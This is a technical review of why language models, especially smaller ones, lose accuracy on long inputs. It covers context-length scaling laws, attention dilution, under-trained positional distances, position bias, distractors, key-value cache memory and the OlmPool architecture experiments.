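The 13B model scores higher at every length but is not noticeably less affected by length, since both models lose about 65 points between 4K and 128K. The same is true of the other four extended windows. In all five, the 13B loses at least as many points as the 7B between 4K and the end of the window, and up to 5.6 more. However, the 13B keeps a slightly larger share of its 4K score in four of the five. A claim that larger models "degrade less" can therefore depend on whether the author measures the loss in points or percentages.

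Window length affected the score more than parameter count did. On inputs of 32K tokens, the 7B model scored 31.7 percent with a 32K window and 53.0 percent with a 64K window. Doubling the parameters while keeping the 32K window raised the score only to 37.8 percent. Montgomery and colleagues suggest extending a model's window well past the length of the inputs people will give it.

Newer model families give mixed evidence. In the RULER scores from Sassella and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B lost 28.6 points between 4K and 32K, while the 12B version lost half as many. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B lost 3.7 and 3.8 points. Both still scored around 90 percent at 32K, so a difference between them might appear only on longer or harder inputs.

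### Why there can be a best length

A model's answers can get worse with longer text, even though the text gives it more information. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), explain this by splitting a model's error into two parts. They start from the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

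Suppose a predictor can use only the last *l* tokens. Then

total loss(*l*) = ideal loss(*l*) + approximation loss(*l*)

The ideal loss, or Bayes risk, is the loss a perfect predictor would still have with only those *l* tokens. It falls as *l* grows, because a perfect predictor can use whatever is relevant in the added text and ignore the rest. The approximation loss measures how far the real model's probabilities are from the perfect predictor's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if the two match.

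The split is exact for any model. Shi and colleagues also assume that approximation loss rises with length. With more text, the perfect predictor takes more possible connections into account, which makes it harder to imitate with a fixed number of parameters. A long transcript that includes the user's peanut allergy could only help a perfect predictor, but for a real model, the recipes and shopping lists around the allergy also make the task harder.

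The best length is where the two effects balance. On ordinary web text, Shi and colleagues found that the ideal loss roughly follows a constant plus *c*/*l*ᵞ, so each added stretch of text helps less than the one before. (Nobody can observe a perfect predictor, so they used well-trained models in its place.) For a simple example, let *γ* be 1, measure *l* in thousands of tokens, and let the approximation loss rise in a straight line, *b* + *al*. Then

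total loss(*l*) = constant + *c*/*l* + *b* + *al*

The slope of this curve is −*c*/*l*² + *a*. It is negative for short inputs, where more text helps, and positive for long ones, where more text hurts. The best length is where the slope is zero, at *l** = √(*c*/*a*). If *c* is 36 and *a* is 1, the best length is 6,000 tokens. For a model whose approximation loss rises a quarter as fast, *a* is 0.25 and the best length doubles to 12,000.

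The term *b* has no effect on the best length. A model with a smaller *b* makes better predictions at every length, but its loss starts to rise at the same point. Similarly, in the Llama 2 scores, the 13B model is better throughout but loses about as much as the smaller model as the text gets longer. Shi and colleagues write that a stronger model has a longer optimal length because its approximation loss is lower, but the optimal length increases only if that loss rises more slowly. It is plausible that more parameters slow the rise, but this does not follow from the formula.

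There may also be no best length. If the approximation loss levels off sooner than the ideal loss, more text keeps helping. When a task's useful information is far back in the text, the ideal loss keeps falling for longer, so the best length for the same model is greater.

### What happens when part of the text is hidden

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea by training versions of a small GPT-2 model, an early OpenAI design, with different context lengths and 200 to 750 million tokens of text. The best context length increased with the amount of text. All the models had the same design, so this is evidence about training data, not parameter count.

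They also tested finished models. They built inputs of about 16K tokens from RULER's question-answering task, but gave Llama 3.1 8B only the part nearest the question and varied the length of that part. Accuracy rose as the length increased to about 6K tokens, then fell.

If this result is accurate, the effect is surprisingly severe. The answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, so the nearest 6K of 16K tokens would omit it for about five questions in eight. The model may know some answers from training, but it would still be odd for it to do better with those 6K tokens than with the full text. Sassella and colleagues measured an average of 93.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on RULER at 16K, which also makes such a weakness unlikely. Shi and colleagues may have misstated the length, since they give a maximum of 8K for closely related runs on the same chart. The nearest 6K of an 8K input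 would include three-quarters of the answers, and a small decline beyond 6K would be much easier to believe. A different prompt or version of Llama could also have contributed to the result.

In the related runs, they varied how close the answers tended to be to the end of the input. The chance that a question was about a paragraph at distance *x* from the end was proportional to (1 − *x*/*L*)ᵞ, where *L* is the full length and *γ* now sets how strongly the questions favour nearby text. The half of the input nearest the end contains 50 percent of the answers at *γ* = 0, 75 percent at *γ* = 1 and about 94 percent at *γ* = 3. As the theory predicts, accuracy usually peaked at a shorter length when the answers were closer to the end.

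The researchers also estimated how much information Llama's internal state held at each text length, a quantity they call intrinsic entropy. It kept rising as the text grew longer, even where accuracy began to fall. This could mean that the information reaches the internal state but the model uses it poorly. However, the measure also counts information irrelevant to the question, so it cannot show that the answer itself reached the internal state.

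Their evidence on parameter count comes from Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. On RULER's word-counting task, performance peaked at a longer length for the 8B and 14B models than for the 4B, and the peak was harder to see. The 4B model's peak was clear with inputs of 16K tokens but hard to find at 8K. The task suits the theory well because the common words occur throughout the list, so once a model has read a good part of it, the rest adds little information but a lot more to count.

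Accuracy on variable tracking kept rising as the models received more of the text, up to the full input. Shi and colleagues think this task is easy enough for current models that their approximation loss stays low. Missing text also lowers accuracy sharply, because a model that lacks one link in the chain can't recover the variables that depend on it.

The results support the idea that a larger model can use more text before it does worse, but only on one task, in one model family and at lengths of 16K tokens or less. Whether the same holds at 100,000 tokens is unknown. Developers can also use the method of hiding text to test a model on their own documents, without knowing anything about its design. If the model scores 95 percent with the nearest 80 percent of the input and 90 percent with all of it, the extra text must be lowering its score, even though both scores look good.

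### A scaling law that includes context

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will do from quantities such as its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Most of them ignore the length of the input. In October 2025, Montgomery and colleagues proposed one that includes it:

*P* = [1 − exp(−*A*(*C*/*C*₀)ᵅ)] × [1 − exp(−*B*(*n*/*n*₀)ᵝ)] × *σ*(*w* − *n*)

*P* is the score on a task, from 0 to 1. *C* is the total computation in training, *n* is the length of the prompt and *w* is the context window, both in tokens. The remaining letters, apart from *σ*, are constants that the researchers fit separately for each task. The first bracket grows with training computation and the second with the length of the prompt, and both level off towards 1. The last factor, a steep S-shaped curve, is close to 1 when the prompt fits in the window and close to 0 when it does not. (Montgomery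 and colleagues print it as *σ*(*n* − *w*), but with the usual definition of *σ* that would penalise the prompts that fit.)

They fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, with windows from 4K to 128K, on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English. They lengthened the prompts by adding up to 511 solved examples of the same task. The formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.0 point out of 100 on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. Scores on arithmetic were low, however. With the published constants, the formula's first bracket is about 0.13 for the 7B model and 0.16 for the 13B, and this caps each model's predicted score however many examples it gets.

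The formula also did fairly well on prompts longer than those it was fitted to. When Montgomery and colleagues fitted it only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, its average errors on longer ones were 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. For five other models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, most errors were below 7 points, but Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher on common sense than the formula predicted. By the researchers' own figures, training computation varied about 80-fold across these five models, which is less than two orders of magnitude, although they describe it as three.

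Parameter count enters the formula only through training computation, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has a higher value than Gemma 2 2B, a model four times its size, because it was trained on far more text. Both Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the fit cannot separate the effect of size from that of extra computation. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the formula to a narrow range of computation and left out differences in data, later training and design.

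The formula also has a more basic limit. It multiplies the effect of computation by the effect of length, so on arithmetic it puts the 13B model about 18 percent above the 7B at every prompt length that fits in the window. Because the formula fixes this ratio in advance, it can't show whether a larger model loses proportionally less performance as prompts get longer.

The assumption that longer prompts cannot lower the score until they overflow the window is reasonable for solved examples, which are all relevant to the task. It does not hold for the same models on RULER, where most of the text is filler. There, the score of the 7B version with a 128K window fell from 77.6 to 12.9 percent as prompts grew longer, even though they still fit in the window. A long chat may be closer to RULER than to a list of solved examples, because much of the earlier text has nothing to do with the latest question.

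## What goes wrong inside a model as its input grows?

A model can fail on text that fits in its window for several reasons. Its attention may spread over too many tokens, or it may have had too little training on links between distant words. It may also make too little use of the middle of the text, or mistake a similar passage for the relevant one. Of these, similar passages have the clearest effect on accuracy, but small models also get worse at maths and code after long stretches of unrelated text, even when they can copy the problem word for word.

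### Attention spreads over more tokens

Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In each head, a function called softmax turns the scores for how well each token's key matches the query into weights. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The weights therefore add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

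Suppose the token that carries a user's peanut allergy scores 8 points above each of *n* other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

*e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + *n*)

Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the weight is 0.75 when *n* is 1,000, 0.23 when it is 10,000 and 0.03 when it is 100,000. The allergy matches the query as well as before, but the total weight is divided among more tokens. To keep a weight of 0.75 among 100,000 tokens, the allergy would need a lead of 12.6 points. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 points to the lead it needs.

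Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. They prove that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the input length to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) contains a similar proof and shows that replacing softmax with a function that gives weak matches a weight of exactly zero can avoid the problem.

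The example illustrates only one head, while real models have many, and irrelevant tokens get widely varying scores. The formula also doesn't include parameter count, so it doesn't by itself show that small models are affected more. They would be if their heads gave relevant tokens a smaller lead over irrelevant ones, but that has to be measured.

Bansal and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, as it searched bank logs for one faulty transaction. To try to raise the attention on that transaction, they kept the stored keys and values and briefly trained only the weights that compute queries, using short stretches of the same log.

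| Log length (tokens) | Accuracy | Attention on the fault | Accuracy after query training | Attention after query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36.0 | 0.46 | 28.0 | 0.42 |
| 2,536 | 6.0 | 0.22 | 14.4 | 0.41 |
| 5,120 | 2.5 | 0.11 | 10.0 | 0.36 |
| 9,560 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 0.25 |

Without query training, attention and accuracy both fall as the logs get longer. The training raises both on all but the shortest logs, which suggests that lost attention causes some of the errors. It can't be the only cause, because accuracy after query training still halves between 512 and 2,536 tokens while attention barely changes. Longer logs also contain more transactions to check. In a similar test with a bug hidden in 10,000 tokens of code, query training raised accuracy from 10.0 to 20.2 percent and attention from 0.12 to 0.35.

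Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, found a more extreme case in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to name the document that answers a query, using 256 documents at a time, and then gave it up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. On web search questions, it chose the right document 95.8 percent of the time when given 500 documents and 0.2 percent of the time when given 10,000. In one layer, the attention output shrank by only about a third, but the right document's share of it fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and nearly all the rest came from the wrong documents.

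Distance cannot explain this collapse, because Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position count at the beginning of every document, so the model treated them all as equally close to the query. To reduce the competition between documents, they also let later layers attend only to the 256 documents that had scored highest in an earlier layer. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2 to 18.8 percent on the web questions and from 0.5 to 78.5 percent on a set of questions about Wikipedia. A conventional search model built from the same base scored 20.2 and 79.5 percent, so much of the remaining loss probably occurs because the search itself is harder.

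Larger models are affected too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the web questions over the same range. A 360-million-parameter version of the specialised model collapsed earlier than the 0.6-billion-parameter version, but it came from a different model family, so its size may not be the reason.

### Long distances are rare in training

*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models handle distant text badly because they have seen too few examples of tokens that far apart in training. In a text of *L* tokens, *L* − *i* pairs are *i* tokens apart, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the greatest distance. Many training documents are also short, which makes long distances rarer still. When SlimPajama, a large public training set, was cut into pieces of up to 2,048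 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent of the total.

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. They defined effective length as the longest input in which a model could find at least two of four needles. The 4K model reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. But both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after training on about 100 billion occurrences of that distance. This fits the explanation well, although two models are a small sample.

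They also tested the idea on finished models, without further training, using a method called STRING. It replaces distances rarely seen in training with smaller, better-trained ones. In a nine-token text, for example, the distances from the last token to each token, ending with itself, are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes the first six to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and leaves the last three as they are. It then adds a small offset to the six changed distances so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest.

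With inputs of 128K tokens, STRING raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the four-needle test from 66.0 to 95.2 percent, but its RULER score only from 77.0 to 80.0 percent. Among RULER's tasks, variable tracking improved most, from 70.4 to 88.1, while the aggregation tasks rose by less than two points. Poorly learned distances therefore seem to explain many failures to find a fact, but few failures to count words across a whole text.

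The problem may be worse in some large models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.6 percent on the same RULER test, ten points below the 8B model, and STRING raised the 70B model's score to 81.7 percent.

Later work suggests that how often distant text is useful in training also matters. The review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes LongRoPE2, a context-extension method based on the finding that few training samples have real long-distance links. Its developers report an effective context length of 128K for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, though the review warns against assuming the same for other models. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) likewise finds that a model's use of rotary position encoding (RoPE), the position signal in most current models, depends on how far apart related passages are in its training text. Training on long files may therefore teach a model little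 about long distances if each paragraph makes sense on its own.

Bansal and colleagues argue that dilution matters more, because attention in Qwen3-4B collapses even when its position encoding works normally. Switching the encoding off lowered accuracy on the 10,000-token code task from 10.0 to 3.0 percent. This drop shows that the model needs its position signal, but not that it learned the signal well at long distances.

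### Beginning, middle and end

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models made better use of documents at the beginning or end of the input than of those in the middle. With GPT-3.5, moving the relevant document to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

The effect is now much smaller, even in small models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document among five positions. They asked 500 questions in each language, with the models' thinking mode off.

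| Model | Gap between best and worst position, English | Average gap, four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still did best when the answer was near the beginning or end. Among these Qwen3 models, the gap between the best and worst of five positions narrows with size. Chance alone would produce a gap of a point or two, so only the smallest model shows a clear effect in English. Thinking mode made scores more even across positions, though Li and colleagues tested this only on two very large DeepSeek models.

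Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found no notable difference across 11 needle positions. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a million-token window did neglect the middle, but less so on easier tasks. According to the literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the bias can shift with input length. The review also cites a 2025 finding that position matters little in practical retrieval, where misleading passages can also occupy the favoured positions.

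Putting important information first is therefore not a reliable fix. An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often missed needles near the beginning of very long inputs, more than about 90,000 tokens before the question.

Some of the bias comes from the tasks models are trained on. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), by Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, shares its title with the 2023 paper and studies how the pattern arises. Training a model to recall items from anywhere in a list made it favour the beginning, while training that emphasised recent items made it favour the end. Training on both produced the familiar dip in recall for items in the middle. The model's design also contributes, partly through attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention regardless of their content.

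### Distractors

The softmax formula also suggests why the content of the extra text matters. If the allergy scores 15 points above ordinary filler, it still gets a weight of 0.97 among 100,000 tokens of filler. But three tokens scoring only one point below it would cut its weight to 0.48, even without the filler.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded the statement either with neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with other statements in the same form. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly at every length from 8K to 32K tokens, but with similar statements it answered only 11 to 21 percent correctly.

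This contrast overstates how easily the model gets confused. Liu drew the subject of each added statement from a list of 51 nouns, so some statements gave the river a different code. At 32K tokens, the text contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing marked 4821 as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess.

The shorter inputs are more informative because some had no contradictions. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction, the five models answered 97 to 100 percent correctly, despite the codes for other nouns. With at least one contradiction, they scored 25 to 52 percent. Statements in the same form were therefore almost harmless unless they gave a different answer to the same question. Whether this holds for longer inputs is unknown, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

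In Chroma's tests, each distractor differed from the correct answer in a detail. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave a professor's advice instead. A single distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew with input length. Chroma sells search software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, but other researchers have found similar effects at a fixed length. *A Controllable Examination* reports a strong negative correlation between distractor density and the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B model it tested.

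In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 12B scored close to 100 percent with unrelated distractors and about 85 percent with distractors in the same format as the answer. This is weak evidence, because the study's only statistically significant drop was for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model. With the relevant passage placed furthest from the question, the model's accuracy fell from 44.7 to 37.8 percent as the number of distractors rose from one to four. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was between distractors, which suggests that position and competition from distractors can together reduce accuracy.

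Removing some of the distractors may not help much. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that a small share of hard distractors caused most of the drop in performance, and that adding more made little further difference. Filtering helped mainly by shortening the input, unless it removed nearly all of the hard distractors.

Distractors may do harm by drawing attention away from the correct statement. Across 126,473 trials on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, Liu found that attention on the correct statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much the models' predictions worsened, while input length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, predictions stayed accurate until attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual level, and then worsened quickly.

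Other measurements fit this account. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to distractors when it answered wrongly. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identified attention heads whose focus on irrelevant text coincided with less support for the right answer. But these are correlations, and a model that is already going wrong may attend to more of the text as a result.

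### Failing with the evidence in reach

The most puzzling results come from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tasks were maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval) and a simple exercise in adding three of 50 listed numbers. Each input gave the necessary information first, then filler, then the question.

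Adding essays as filler lowered both small models' accuracy on every task, mostly within the first 7,500 tokens. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite the information and question exactly. Llama recited 97 percent of the multiple-choice problems without a mistake, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy on the same problems still fell by 24.2 points.

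Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space. They also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, while keeping the distance between the information and the question the same. In another version, they put the blank space before the information, so that the information was right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, with about 30,000 tokens of filler.

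| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks before | Masked text between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding numbers | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, maths | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, questions | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, code | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, adding numbers | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
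| Mistral, maths | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, questions | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, code | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

(Scores without filler varied by up to about six points between runs. Each change is relative to its own run.)

The paper's summary reports drops of 13.9 to 85 percent across all five models, but the large losses with essays come from the two small ones. The closed models were given only the blank-space test, and most of them lost much less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on maths. Claude's results for two tasks are identical in every column, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

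"Perfect retrieval" is also too strong, because Mistral's recitation score on the multiple-choice problems fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens. More importantly, a model that can recite a passage when asked may still fail to use it while solving a problem. The multiple-choice prompt required the option number immediately, so the model could not copy out the facts first. In *RecaLLM* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B found the right value in a list 80.6 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 40.7 percent of the time in the middle of its reasoning, even when the researchers supplied the exact words that came before the value.

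Liu disputes the claim that length alone harms performance. Masking filler leaves a long gap in the position count that does not occur in training. In Liu's test with secret codes, masking about 32K tokens of numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space also lowered the model's score, from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for ordinary neutral text.

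These objections weaken the masked and blank-space results, but they do not explain the losses with essays, which are ordinary text and have little in common with a maths problem. Looking up a code is also much easier than calculating or programming. Liu did not test visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions beyond 4K tokens, so the effect of length on harder tasks is still uncertain. Long inputs may also change how a model works through a problem. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), longer prompts cut the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by up to half, and accuracy fell most on medium and hard problems. It is unclear whether smaller models do the same.

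As a remedy, Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the relevant information, then giving it only that text and the question in a new prompt. On maths problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also added 5.6 percentage points with no filler, so part of the gain is unrelated to length.

The remedy depends on the model copying accurately. In these maths problems, the information was easy to find because it was in one labelled block at the beginning. On RULER's question-answering tasks, where the model must first find the right documents, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. Du and colleagues left the small models out of that test because recitation errors lowered their scores. Someone using a small model on real documents should check what it recites before discarding the original, since any fact it leaves out will be missing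 from the second prompt.

### Which causes have researchers tested directly?

Experiments that add or remove distractors show that distractors cause errors. The evidence that they do so by taking attention from the answer is mostly correlational. Liu describes the link between attention and errors as predictive rather than causal, because the study measured attention without changing it.

Limiting the competition or retraining the queries restored part of the lost accuracy, which is some causal evidence for dilution. However, retraining the queries may also help in other ways, and Gollapudi and colleagues used a model built only for document search. For under-trained distances, STRING is causal evidence that changing the position signal helps already trained models find facts, but the claim that the weakness arose because those distances were rare in training rests on a correlation in two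 small models.

Moving the same document within the input shows that position can affect accuracy, and Salvatore and colleagues showed that training can create this position bias. Du and colleagues also changed the input directly, so their results are causal evidence that adding filler harms small models. Those results do not identify the mechanism, because essays, blanks and masks each change more than the input's length.

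None of this evidence establishes that any particular mechanism is generally worse in small models. The comparison of Qwen3 models suggests that position effects are worse in smaller models, but it covers only one model family and 20 documents at a time.

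## Why do models of the same size differ so much?

Two models with the same number of parameters can store and read earlier text in different ways. Many of these differences exist to save memory, because the key-value cache for a long input can take up as much space as the model itself. Some of these memory-saving methods make a model worse at using long text, especially when combined. When researchers trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, scores on 32K-token inputs ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Differences in how a model is trained, and in the settings of the software that runs it, can matter just as much.

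### How much memory the text takes

For every token, each full-attention layer stores keys and values. Several heads may share them, so what counts is the number of key-value heads, not the number of heads that compute queries. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. One token therefore takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. At 16 bits, a number takes two bytes.

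Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16-bit precision, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) in the key-value cache, so a full window of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB. The model's parameters take about 15 GiB at the same precision, so filling the window roughly doubles the memory the model needs.

Qwen3.5-9B is slightly larger and accepts twice as much text, but its full cache takes half the space. According to Qwen's published configuration file, only 8 of the model's 32 layers have full attention, with 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 256. That comes to 32 KiB per token, or 8 GiB for 262,144 tokens. The other 24 layers keep a state whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Based on the same file, this state takes about 48 MiB, as much as the cache for 1,536 tokens.

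A smaller cache also makes replies faster, since the software reads it again for each new token.

### What designers change

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, whereas in the original design each query head has its own. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set. Without sharing, its full cache would take 64 GiB instead of 16. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives speed and cache size as the reasons for using grouped-query attention. The drawback is that query heads with shared keys can differ less in which parts of the text they attend to.

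Sliding-window attention limits most layers to the latest few thousand tokens. Olmo 3, a model family from Ai2, has three layers with a window of 4,096 tokens for every layer with full attention. On a 65,536-token input, this cuts the cache to about 30 percent of its full size. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for every full one. If the user mentioned a peanut allergy 50,000 tokens ago, only the full-attention layers can look it up directly.

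Query-key normalisation saves no memory. Its purpose is to keep training stable, because very large queries and keys can produce extreme attention scores that disrupt it. The model rescales each query *q* (and each key in the same way) before comparing them:

*q̂* = *γ* × *q* / RMS(*q*)

RMS(*q*) is the square root of the average squared number in *q*, and *γ* is a set of scaling factors learned in training. The normalisation also limits how far one token can stand out. If the model normalises each head separately, with a head dimension of 128 and *γ* equal to 1, no attention score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. Training can raise that limit through *γ*, but a head can no longer make one token stand out by giving it an unusually large key. That could matter on long inputs, where a relevant token's score must exceed the others by more to keep the same attention weight.

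### The OlmPool experiment

Released models differ in their data as well as their design, so comparing them can't show which design choices matter. In April 2026, Ai2 released *OlmPool*, a set of models built to separate their effects. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, in the same order. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens, using texts of up to 64K tokens, to extend its context window. The whole set took about 170,000 processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s.

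The researchers varied four choices, each found in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families: grouped-query attention, sliding windows, query-key normalisation, and training on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 before extending the context window. In some models, query-key normalisation came with a change in where the layers normalise their results.

On HELMET at 32K tokens, most of these choices cost little alone. Sliding windows and shorter training texts each lowered scores by an average of one to two points. The results for four models without query-key normalisation show what can happen in combination:

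| | 32 key-value heads (no sharing) | 8 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Sliding windows in three of every four layers | 53.7 | 44.8 |

Sharing heads alone lowers the score by 2.0 points and sliding windows alone lower it by 0.7, but combining them lowers it by 9.6, much more than the sum of 2.7. Across several comparisons, adding sliding windows to models with shared heads lowered the score by about 9 points. A likely reason is that sliding windows leave only a few layers that can attend to distant text, and sharing heads gives those layers fewer distinct keys for locating it.

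The lowest score, 29.9, came from a model with sliding windows, shared heads and query-key normalisation. It is 47 percent below the highest score, 56.4, and 45 percent below the score of the model with none of the four design choices. The best model is slightly larger than the others, at 8.1 billion parameters, and has 16 key-value heads. The number of these design choices in a model explains 67 percent of the variation in scores, more than a formula with a separate weight for each choice. Models with all four did not always do worse than models with three, perhaps because sliding windows and short training texts both limit what a layer can attend to early in training.

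The estimates for single design choices are uncertain. Two models with the same design, differing only in their random starting values, scored 42.9 and 47.4, so a gap of one or two points between two models could easily be chance. The 9-point loss is harder to attribute to chance because it recurs across comparisons. The design with the lowest score was trained only once, so some of its 26.5-point deficit may be chance.

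Query-key normalisation had the largest effect of any single choice, but how large depended on the rest of the design. Removing both query-key normalisation and the change in where layers normalise their results from the Olmo 3 design raised the score by 6 points. Adding both to the Llama 3 design lowered the score by 3.8 points, while adding only query-key normalisation lowered it by 1 point, from 52.4 to 51.4.

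Models of the same size differ in how much their scores drop with longer input, as well as in overall score. After the extension, the best model fell from 60.8 with 8K tokens of input to 56.4 with 32K, a loss of 7 percent. The worst fell from 42.9 to 29.9, a loss of 30 percent. Design seems to affect the size of this drop, while the comparison of Llama 2 7B and 13B did not show such an effect for parameter count.

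### Why short tests miss the problem

Before the extension, the 26 models looked much alike. Their average results on 16 short benchmarks explain only 17 percent of the variation in their later HELMET scores, and how well they predicted their training text explains 29 percent. HELMET itself, run with 8K tokens before the extension, explains 32 percent. A developer who chose a design by these measures could end up with a model that scores 26 points lower on long inputs, and would find out only after most of the training was over.

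More training on long texts did not close the gap between designs. Bertsch and colleagues extended three designs (Llama 3's, Olmo 3's and the worst in the set) with 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens of this training. All three improved, but the worst design after 50 billion tokens still scored below the Llama 3 design after 1 billion. Those 50 billion tokens made up 26 percent of all the text the model had trained on.

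They also checked whether the gap was a side effect of stopping training early, by continuing the main training of two designs to 2 trillion tokens and trying the extension at several points. The gap stayed about the same from 140 billion tokens onwards. A different extension method, which used 32K-token texts before 64K ones, gave lower scores overall but ranked the three designs it was tried on in the same order.

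Design alone doesn't explain the differences between models. With the same training, the Qwen3 design scored 46.9 on HELMET and the Llama 3 design scored 52.4. Yet the released Qwen3-8B beats Llama 3.1 8B both on RULER at 32K tokens and on Roig's questions about business documents. Alibaba's training evidently more than made up for any disadvantage in the design. OlmPool is good evidence of how design affects performance when everything else is equal, but models from different companies rarely differ only in design. It can't explain a case like Velvet-14B's collapse without more information about how Almawave trained the model.

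### Attention sinks

One pattern in OlmPool conflicts with a common view of attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention regardless of their content. Sinks are usually near the beginning of the input, and they probably form because attention weights have to add up to one. A head that detects mentions of allergies will find nothing relevant in most sentences, but its weight still has to go somewhere. If nearly all of it goes to an opening token whose value adds almost nothing to the result, the head has almost no effect.

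In OlmPool, models with stronger attention sinks did better on long inputs, although researchers have generally considered sinks a flaw, partly because they seem to make models harder to compress. Bertsch and colleagues measured how much attention went to the first 100 visible tokens in 100 long documents, and this share explains 38 percent of the variation in long-context scores. Sinks were weaker in models with query-key normalisation and in the full-attention layers of models with sliding windows.

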